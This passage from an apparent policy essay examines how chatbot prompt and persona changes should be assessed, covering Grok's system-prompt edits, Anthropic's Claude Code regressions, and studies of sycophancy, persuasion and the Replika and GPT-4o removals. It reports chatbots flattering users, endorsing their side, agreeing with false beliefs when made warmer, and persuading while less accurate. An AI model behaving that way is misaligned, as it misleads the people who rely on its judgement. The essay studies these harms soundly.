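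Users can also ask the chatbot for its prompt, as they did in February, but the answer is weak evidence. Willison discusses a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, refused to show its instructions, though he later thought this might be a display fault. When another user obtained a prompt, Willison suspected that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search, but he concluded that it was impossible to tell.

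Outsiders therefore cannot verify that the published prompt is the one in use. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests that companies could allow this check through hardware-signed attestation. A secure chip in the server would compute a short fingerprint of the prompt and sign it with a key that the company cannot copy. Anyone could then compare it with the fingerprint of the published text. Chan warns that this might slow the system down.

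The fingerprint would also have to cover everything that reaches the model. Otherwise, it would have matched in July while the retired instructions were active. This is hard to do because part of the text can differ for each user. Willison noted that in 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. A company would have to attest to both the fixed wording and the code that assembles the prompt, and let outsiders inspect that code.

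Publication also continues only as long as the company is willing. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. He had either overlooked xAI's repository or no longer counted it.

### What xAI's risk frameworks cover

xAI treats the system prompt as a safety measure. In its risk management framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) lists the prompt among the means of making Grok refuse criminal requests, and explains that it also uses the prompt to tell models not to deceive users. Yet Chan observes that the document describes no measure to prevent unauthorised changes to the prompt. He is right, and the omission is striking three months after xAI had promised such measures. The framework's section on information security is about the theft of models.

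Later versions come closer to covering the prompt. In December 2025 xAI (2025) added periodic audits and role-based access controls, which limit employees' access according to their jobs, but it presented these controls as a way to stop unauthorised transfer of the weights. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) mentions insider threats and promises to give staff the least access they need. That promise could well cover the prompt, though xAI does not mention it. The company also lists occasions when it may re-evaluate a model, such as the release of an updated model or a serious incident. A prompt edit would count only if xAI already had reason to think the edit had materially changed the risk.

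These documents mostly concern catastrophic risks, so xAI may have controls on prompt edits that it has not published. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the company an F and found that no procedure connected a breach of its risk thresholds to deployment decisions. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI published its latest framework, which makes acceptable risk a condition of release.

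### Locks and logs before assessments

A duty to assess changes before release works only if changes pass through a release process. By xAI's account, the company never decided to release the February and May edits, so nobody would have had a reason to start an assessment. A company first needs to ensure that no edit can bypass the release process. It can restrict who may alter the live prompt, set its servers to reject any version that a second person has not approved, and keep a log that staff cannot rewrite. These controls don't require anyone to judge whether an edit is important, so they can cover trivial edits too with little extra work.

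They would probably have stopped the February edit, whose author had not asked, and would have stopped the May edit unless the person responsible could switch them off. The July update is different because xAI has not described it as unauthorised, although Chan does. In the post-mortem reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI says that it tests the bot before releasing changes and tries its prompt against the range of users on X, but it does not say whether the code update went through those tests. Even without those tests, an automatic comparison of the full text reaching the model before and after the update would have shown eleven extra instructions. A duty to check prompt changes should therefore apply whenever that text changes, whichever file an engineer has edited.

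Supporters of mandatory assessment can reply that the law would itself produce these controls. If xAI faced a fine whenever an unassessed change reached users, it would soon find a way to lock the prompt. This is a good reply, but it depends on how legislators word the duty. If the law required a company to assess only the changes it releases, xAI could answer that it never released the May edit. Making the company liable for any unassessed change that reaches users, whoever made it, would remove that excuse and give the company a strong reason to build the controls.

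A regulator would still have to find out about the breach. Anyone could see that something was wrong when Grok answered a baseball question by talking about South Africa, but an edit that slightly shifted its answers about an election might go unnoticed unless a log recorded it. Requiring the log and the access controls explicitly is safer than hoping companies will infer them from a duty to assess.

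A slow review process could also encourage employees to bypass it. The employee who made the February edit meant to help, and such an employee is more likely to wait an hour for a colleague's approval than two weeks for a full assessment. Urgent fixes also need a quick process, though they can still be subject to the same access controls and logging.

Access controls can stop staff from making unauthorized edits, but they do not restrain an owner who wants the chatbot to change. The Decoder reports that Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it before xAI deliberately edited the system prompt in July. Those edits would have passed any check on who was allowed to make them. An impact assessment could have measured the political shift before the edits reached users, but xAI might have considered the shift a success.

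## Changed defaults and prompts in Claude Code, 2026

Unlike xAI, which made unreviewed edits to Grok, Anthropic tested three changes to Claude Code before releasing them in March and April 2026, but each still made the product worse. Claude Code is a coding agent: a user describes a task, and Claude reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it considers the task finished. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. According to Anthropic's post-mortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, all three changes affected this harness and none affected the API.

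These cases concern the quality of Claude's work, not flattery. They are useful because Anthropic explained in unusual detail what it changed, which tests each change passed and how users responded.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
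| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

### A lower default that most users kept

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it used up subscribers' usage limits more slowly. Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a dialog box inside the product, so the change was not silent.

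Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to find, with a startup notice, an effort selector and the return of "ultrathink", a keyword users can type to request more thinking. Most users still stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default.

Anthropic doesn't say how many users switched, or whether those who stayed on medium were content with it. Some may have preferred the speed, and others may have closed the dialog box without reading it. Either way, notice did little to change what most people used, which depended largely on the company's default. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Code effort level and model selection* encouraged this reliance on defaults by telling users to start with the default effort for each model. The guide also explains that effort affects thinking time, how many files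 Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back. Someone on a lower setting may therefore get a confident answer based on fewer files.

Tests can easily understate the harm of lowering a model's default effort. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) tested one model on code with eight planted faults and on ten maths and counting problems, running each test three times at each of low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks. Only the time differed, with high effort taking about 50% longer than low effort on the code. Saxton warns that the result doesn't show how effort affects long, hard work, since the model could already do all these tasks at low effort. A company that tested only such tasks would conclude that lowering the default does no harm.

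Anthropic's tests did show a small loss of quality, which the company accepted in exchange for speed. Anthropic says in the same post-mortem that it never intentionally degrades its models, but that is true only if a small, deliberate loss like this one doesn't count. A limit on the acceptable loss, set in advance, might have prevented this change, though more testing would not have.

### The fault that erased Claude's reasoning

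A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends Claude the conversation so far at each turn. This normally includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. To avoid reprocessing this text every time, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache and delete it after a period of inactivity. If the user returns after that, the servers must process the whole conversation again, which delays the response and counts against the user's usage limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which the first message after an hour's break in a 900,000-token conversation would use up a significant part of the user's limit.

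On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by clearing old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer came back from lunch and worked through ten more turns, Claude should have had its reasoning from all ten, but it had only the most recent block. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step. It could still see its earlier actions, but it increasingly lacked the reasoning behind them.

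The repeated clearing also altered the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process the text again. This raised users' costs, which the change was meant to reduce, and Anthropic believes it explains why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic had not caught the bug in several human and automated reviews, in tests of the code's parts and of the whole product, or in everyday use by its staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause.

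Idle sessions are common for some people, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but leaving a long task overnight is not unusual. An assessment that began by listing how people use the product would probably have included a test of resumed sessions.

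Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that reviewers had been missing context, though a test on code already known to be faulty doesn't show how many false alarms the newer model would raise. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code's code and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight. Repeated review will still miss a fault if the reviewer cannot access the code that reveals it.

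### A prompt line that passed weeks of testing

Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic says this made the model smarter on hard problems but also made it use more tokens. Before the model's release on 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) to 25 words. The line also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

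Staff tested the line for several weeks and found no decline on the evaluations they ran. While investigating users' complaints, they ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It doesn't say exactly how the limit lowered performance, but a likely explanation is that the model uses some of the text between actions to work out what it has found and what to do next, so the limit also reduced its reasoning.

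Anthropic found the responsible line by ablation, as xAI had with Grok's instructions. For a 40-line prompt, testers would run the full prompt and 40 versions, each missing a different line, on the same tasks. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was hurting performance.

Ablation removes lines from the finished prompt one at a time, so it can catch problems that testing each change separately would miss. OpenAI's separate tests missed such problems before the GPT-4o update. Anthropic says the length limits hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes. When two lines do harm only together, removing either one improves the score, so ablation reveals both. But if either line alone is enough to keep the score low, removing just one doesn't help, and ablation misses both. Testers could also remove every pair of lines, but a 40-line prompt has 780 pairs.

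A drop of 3 per cent is also hard to detect. Suppose Claude solves 80 per cent of tasks with the old prompt and 77 per cent with the new one. By a standard sample-size calculation, testers would need about 2,900 tasks for each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they used the same tasks for both prompts, but with a few hundred they would often miss the drop. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its first set of evaluations. Only one evaluation in the broader set showed the drop, so the choice of tasks may have mattered as much as their number.

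The problem may not have ended on 20 April. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found verbosity instructions still in the prompt after that date, and treats the user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This evidence is thin because the instruction the user quoted, to be "short and concise", differs from the line Anthropic withdrew, and InfoQ describes no controlled test of the workaround. A public log of prompt edits would settle the question.

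### Why it looked like a general decline

Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and they affected different people. A programmer who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight would have noticed only the forgetfulness, while one who kept the default effort and started a new session each morning would have noticed only the lower effort. To anyone reading the complaints together, Claude Code seemed to be getting worse with no clear pattern. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three problems was active between 10 and 16 April, except perhaps for users who had not installed the latest version.

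A fault that affects few people is also hard to see in averages. Suppose 2 per cent of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a fault affecting one session in ten raises the rate to 6 per cent among those sessions. The overall rate rises only to 2.4 per cent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

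InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first. This is consistent with lower effort and lost reasoning, but the audit cannot show how much each contributed. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec told Forbes his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, so it is not comparable to Anthropic's 3 per cent, which comes from one evaluation of one prompt line.

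Anthropic's first response made matters worse. Nolan reports that executives attributed the complaints to changes made to reduce delays and token use, and said the public changelog had listed them, which left some users feeling "gaslit". A changelog lists intended changes, so even a complete one could not have included a bug that nobody had found. Many customers also suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure but said the faults had specific technical causes. Both explanations could be true, since all three changes were partly meant to reduce computation.

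The users who complained could see Claude's mistakes. But in automated pipelines, where software passes Claude's output to the next step, quality drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream", according to a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ.

### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints the year before. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published on 17 September 2025, traced them to three faults in the infrastructure that runs its models.

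The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending 0.8 per cent of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. A change on 29 August to how the company balanced load between servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. The peak on Amazon's Bedrock service was 0.18 per cent of requests. Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix by 18 September.

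A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a much larger share of users. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30 per cent chance of at least one being misrouted, if each request is independent. They were not independent, because once a request had reached the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. The affected users therefore fared much worse than the average suggests.

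The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It produced odd characters and broken code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in sampling, the step at which the system picks the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug made this method unreliable. If the method misses the most probable token, the system picks from less probable ones. In the earlier example of three words with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, losing the first would leave the other two with 75 and 25 per cent. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, although the model's weights were intact.

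Nobody at Anthropic had decided to change how Claude behaved in these cases, so a duty to assess changes in behaviour would not have covered the load-balancing change of 29 August unless it also applied to infrastructure. It would be better to send the same test questions to every type of server continuously and compare the answers. Anthropic promised something similar: more sensitive evaluations in more places and better tools for investigating users' reports. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticized Anthropic for relying on evaluations when ordinary software tests seemed to be missing. Seven months later, the caching bug passed the software tests and the prompt line passed the evaluations, so neither kind of test is enough alone.

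### Anthropic's new controls

After the 2026 failures, Anthropic adopted what amounts to voluntary change control for Claude Code. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to keep removing individual lines to test their effect. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and told developers to limit model-specific changes to the intended model. It also promised that more staff would use the exact public version.

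Any change that might reduce intelligence would also go through a wider set of evaluations, a soak period and a gradual rollout. In a soak period, a change runs in a limited setting for some time so that slow or rare faults can appear before wider release. In a gradual rollout, the company gives the change to a small share of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. If 5 per cent of users had received the caching change first, the company could have measured that their usage limits were draining faster than everyone else's, without waiting for complaints. But the fault would still have reached those users, and an assessment before release is meant to prevent that.

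The controls would work best against problems like the prompt line, since Anthropic found that one through a broader evaluation. They are less certain to catch another caching bug, because the bug was hidden in the public version too. They would do least to prevent another change like the lower effort default, where staff already knew about the loss. Anthropic has not published how large a drop would stop a release, how long a soak period lasts or who makes the decision. It can also relax the rules whenever they become inconvenient, and running every evaluation for every edit takes resources.

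The new rules cover testing more than disclosure. InfoQ quoted a commenter who asked Anthropic to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed". The company instead set up an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, and promised to share the same updates on GitHub. It did not promise to announce every prompt edit. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original version of its Fable 5 model in June (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). Users would not have learned about those safeguards through better evaluations.

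Much of the testing procedure would work for a chatbot's manner as well as for code. A company can remove lines from a persona prompt one at a time and count how often the model endorses a bad plan, but it has to decide to measure that. Anthropic's soak periods and gradual rollouts apply to changes that could "trade off against intelligence", and a line that makes Claude warmer might not seem to qualify. It would still go through the evaluations required for every prompt edit, but Anthropic hasn't said whether these test for sycophancy.

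## How changes in a chatbot's manner affect its users

A duty to assess new personas and prompts makes sense only if they affect people. In experiments, what a chatbot endorses or asserts can change what people believe and intend to do, while a friendlier tone on its own seems to change little. In practice, though, training a model to sound friendlier can also change what it asserts. Users who have grown attached to a chatbot can also suffer when its maker changes its manner, even to make it safer. The experiments support a narrower claim than one argument for the duty, which holds that a company that edits a chatbot's character intervenes in the minds of everyone who relies on it.

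### Agreement and the user's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person asking for advice and GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference that sycophancy made to these ratings.

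| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The live chat is the most realistic test, and it produced the smallest effects. Its sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Some participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who received criticism from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50 per cent of those who received flattery.

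The study measured opinions and intentions straight after one exchange, so it does not show how many participants later apologised or what effect months of flattery would have. In the live chats, the chatbot was given only the participant's side, and some participants may well have been in the right. The study also had no neutral chatbot, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that objects, and an ordinary update would change a chatbot's manner by less than that.

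Suppose an update makes a chatbot take the user's side in 10 more of every 100 such conversations. If each of those 10 has the effect seen in the live chats, users will on average feel more in the right by only about 0.1 points, though the people in those 10 conversations will get the full effect. Judging by the spread of the live-chat ratings, a company would need about 3,800 people per version to detect this average shift, compared with about 40 to detect the full effect. It is much easier to count how often each version takes the user's side in scripted conversations, and to rely on experiments like the live-chat one for evidence that the difference matters.

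Users are unlikely to report sycophancy themselves. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the same source. They often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". These preferences help to explain why OpenAI's A/B test favoured the April 2025 update. Outside the laboratory, opinion is divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in 9.46 per cent of the online discussions it examined and positive feelings in 9.96 per cent. Some who liked it said that validation had helped them, which is plausible for someone who tends to blame themselves unfairly.

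Labelling replies as AI-written did not protect people either. Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much. Cheng and colleagues did not test a notice that a chatbot had become more agreeable, but their result gives some reason to doubt that such a notice would be enough. They suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before release.

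### Why warmth can make answers worse

In the first of these experiments, warm, human-like wording had no significant effect on participants' judgement or their willingness to make amends. A company might therefore be able to make its chatbot friendlier safely if the advice stayed the same, but training a model to be warm can also change its advice, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

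In one study, researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and put the same questions to the original and warm versions. The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points, which is a better guide to the typical effect than the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

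The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question, and to 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original model corrects the mistake. A company that tested only plain factual questions would underestimate the damage to the people most likely to want a warm chatbot.

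To check whether any kind of training would have had this effect, the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so warmth is the likely cause. The problem barely showed up on common benchmarks. The warm models refused harmful requests at similar rates to the originals and did about as well on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge.

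Asking for warmth in the system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects, but performance still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users stated mistaken beliefs. OpenAI's January 2026 edit to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational was broadly similar. The experiment shows that companies should check whether such edits reduce accuracy, particularly when users are mistaken. It doesn't show that OpenAI's edit caused errors, since companies may have better ways of combining warmth with accuracy.

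Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not people. Their work suggests that a warm manner can lead a chatbot to agree with its users, and Cheng and colleagues' work shows that such agreement can change users' judgement. Neither study tested both steps.

### Two versions of GPT-4o and their power to persuade

A company can also change how strongly its chatbot moves people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Some of them discussed a political issue, for nine minutes on average, with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a set position. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

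Two of the models were versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI used the same product name for both. The earlier version moved opinions by 8.62 points and the later one by 11.76, and the difference was 3.50 points in a direct comparison. The later version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference in persuasiveness to post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. They estimate that building a model with 100 times more computing power than current leaders use would increase persuasiveness by less, about 3.19 points. The later version dates from 27 March 2025, so it is probably the one that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the April update, or close to it.

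The prompt also affected how far models moved opinions: 10.60 points when they were told to argue with facts and evidence, against 8.34 when they were told to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since another model became less accurate but no more persuasive when told to make up information. A likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model asked for more facts begins to supply less accurate ones.

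A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained. Models have kept improving at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

These findings show what models can do when instructed to persuade, which ordinary chatbots are not. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sustain such dense political discussions outside a survey. Nor is persuasion harmful in itself, since people should sometimes change their minds when they learn something true, and 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But xAI shifted the political slant of Grok's answers with a few lines of prompt, and the two versions of GPT-4o show that a chatbot can become more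 persuasive and less accurate at the same time. An assessor would need to measure both persuasiveness and accuracy, because a score for persuasion alone could make the less truthful version look better.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Removing a manner that users are used to can also hurt them. Replika is an app that offers an AI companion, which many users treat as a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content, and gave it 20 days to comply. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without alerting users. Companions that had flirted with paying customers now replied "let's change the subject".

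*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60. People were posting much more overall, but the negative share also rose, from about 25 to 38 per cent. It had hardly moved at the same time the year before. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

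Posts with terms for mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of posts. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious effects on mental health. Of these, 34 explicitly described such struggles and 32 blamed them on changes to Replika. The removal distressed some people, but forum posts cannot show how common this was among all users. The researchers say that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

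They therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, and others that nothing had changed. On a 100-point scale, expected grief averaged 50.6 in the first group and 8.5 in the second. When the company in the scenario let users return to the old version, expected grief after the cold update fell to 39.0, still well above 8.5. In the group told that nothing had changed, the same offer raised expected grief to 16.2, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

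In another experiment, an update that only made the companion better at understanding language also caused some grief, raising the score from 13.9 to 21.4. De Freitas and colleagues explain these results by "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion is no longer the same one. Participants were predicting their reactions to an imagined event, so the pattern matters more than the size of the numbers.

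Replika made its change to protect children, and a duty to assess it should not have stopped the company from obeying the regulator. But during an assessment, the company could have considered whether the restriction had to cover adults and how to warn people. It seems to have used little of its 20 days, since the researchers date the update to the day of the order. On 24 March, it let users who had joined before February restore their original companions, after about seven weeks with the changed ones.

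### The removal of GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI faced a larger version of the same problem when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Users could see the new model's name, so the switch was not silent, but *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) notes that they had little warning and could not stay on the old model. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

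Usage figures can be a poor predictor of users' distress when a chatbot changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's economists classed only about 1.9 per cent of all chats as emotional engagement. Yet *The GPT-4o Shock* reports that many users called GPT-4o a trusted partner or companion and described the change as a loss. A company that ranked an update's effects by the number of conversations involved would have placed this loss near the bottom.

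Some users objected for reasons other than losing a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described a practical dependence on it, such as a workflow built around it. Many paying customers objected mainly to losing the choice of model. Because the posts come from a protest campaign, they show why people objected but not how common these views were among users generally.

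On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work and other uses to a new one. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

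GPT-4o's record of sycophancy was a good reason to retire it, and the users it had flattered most may have missed it most. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. If this happened with GPT-4o, users' protests against its retirement are weak evidence that the model was good for them, though their distress was real.

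*The GPT-4o Shock* argues that regulators have limited time to control a model's behaviour before attachment to it becomes widespread. In the first days after a release, a company can withdraw a bad persona with little harm to users, but a year later its withdrawal may be a loss for many of them. This is a strong reason to assess a new persona before its first release. Once a persona has proved harmful, however, a long assessment of whether to withdraw it would prolong the harm. The company would do better to assess how to withdraw it, including how much notice and what support to give users.

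### What users learn about a system, and when it goes out of date

Devoted users of a companion chatbot notice a change at once, but the greater danger for other users may be that they don't notice. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where people cannot understand why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. If users don't even know that the system has changed, what they learned about its reliability before the change can mislead them.

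As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the plans that a user shows a chatbot are good, and that the chatbot praises 70 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Of every 100 plans, it praises 35 good ones and 5 bad ones, so the user learns that its praise is right 88 per cent of the time. An update then makes the chatbot more encouraging, and it praises 90 per cent of good plans and 50 per cent of bad ones. It now praises 45 good plans and 25 bad ones, so its praise is right only 64 per cent of the time. A user who trusts the praise as much as before will go ahead with far more bad plans, although no single reply looks unusual.

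The same thing can happen when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of grammar questions and 70 per cent of tax questions correctly. A user who asks 100 of each has learned to check only the tax answers. If those checks catch every error, 5 mistakes go unnoticed. An update then raises accuracy on tax to 95 per cent but lowers it on grammar to 88 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 82.5 to 91.5 per cent, but 12 mistakes in the same 200 answers now go unnoticed, because the user still doesn't check the grammar answers.

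One remedy Ferrario and Hatherley discuss is update compatibility, which means keeping a system's behaviour stable where users depend on continuity. In a pre-release assessment, a company could compare the two versions' average scores and also list the questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Ferrario and Hatherley also propose telling users about a change once it passes a set threshold, and suiting the information to each group. A notice can still fail if it is in technical documents that nobody has time to read, or if readers cannot tell what it means for their work.

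The argument is convincing in theory, but there is little direct evidence for it. No published study seems to have measured the same chatbot users before and after a real silent update. The Replika study comes closest in one respect, because it examined a real, unannounced update, but it compared forum posts from before and after the update and did not track individual users.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) did follow individuals, 246 people who used GPT-3.5 on a public research site and later chose to try GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into stable ways of phrasing requests. When they switched, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as when people first start using a chatbot. These users knew they had a new model, which may have prompted them to explore. People who don't know that a model has changed may well keep their old habits.

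In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) studied unannounced model changes in face recognition software rather than a chatbot. Participants looked for matches to historical photographs in eight trials. Each trial randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 model, and the researchers did not tell participants which one it was or whether it had changed. Participants had trouble noticing the switches, even though the choice of model affected their behaviour and performance. Changes in a chatbot's style may be easier to notice than changes in a list of faces, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots.

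The missing study is hard for outsiders to do because they usually hear of a silent update after it has happened, when it is too late to record how users behaved before. The companies could do it much more easily, since they know the date in advance and can compare the same accounts before and after the update. Academic researchers could also recruit a standing panel of users who agree to share their conversations and answer regular questions, then wait for the next change.

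### The Facebook experiment and the ethics of testing on users

Companies already run A/B tests of different versions on their users, usually without asking them. The best-known dispute about this practice concerns a Facebook experiment, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of friends' emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people, positive posts for some and negative posts for others. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to write fewer positive words and more negative ones. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word per thousand written.

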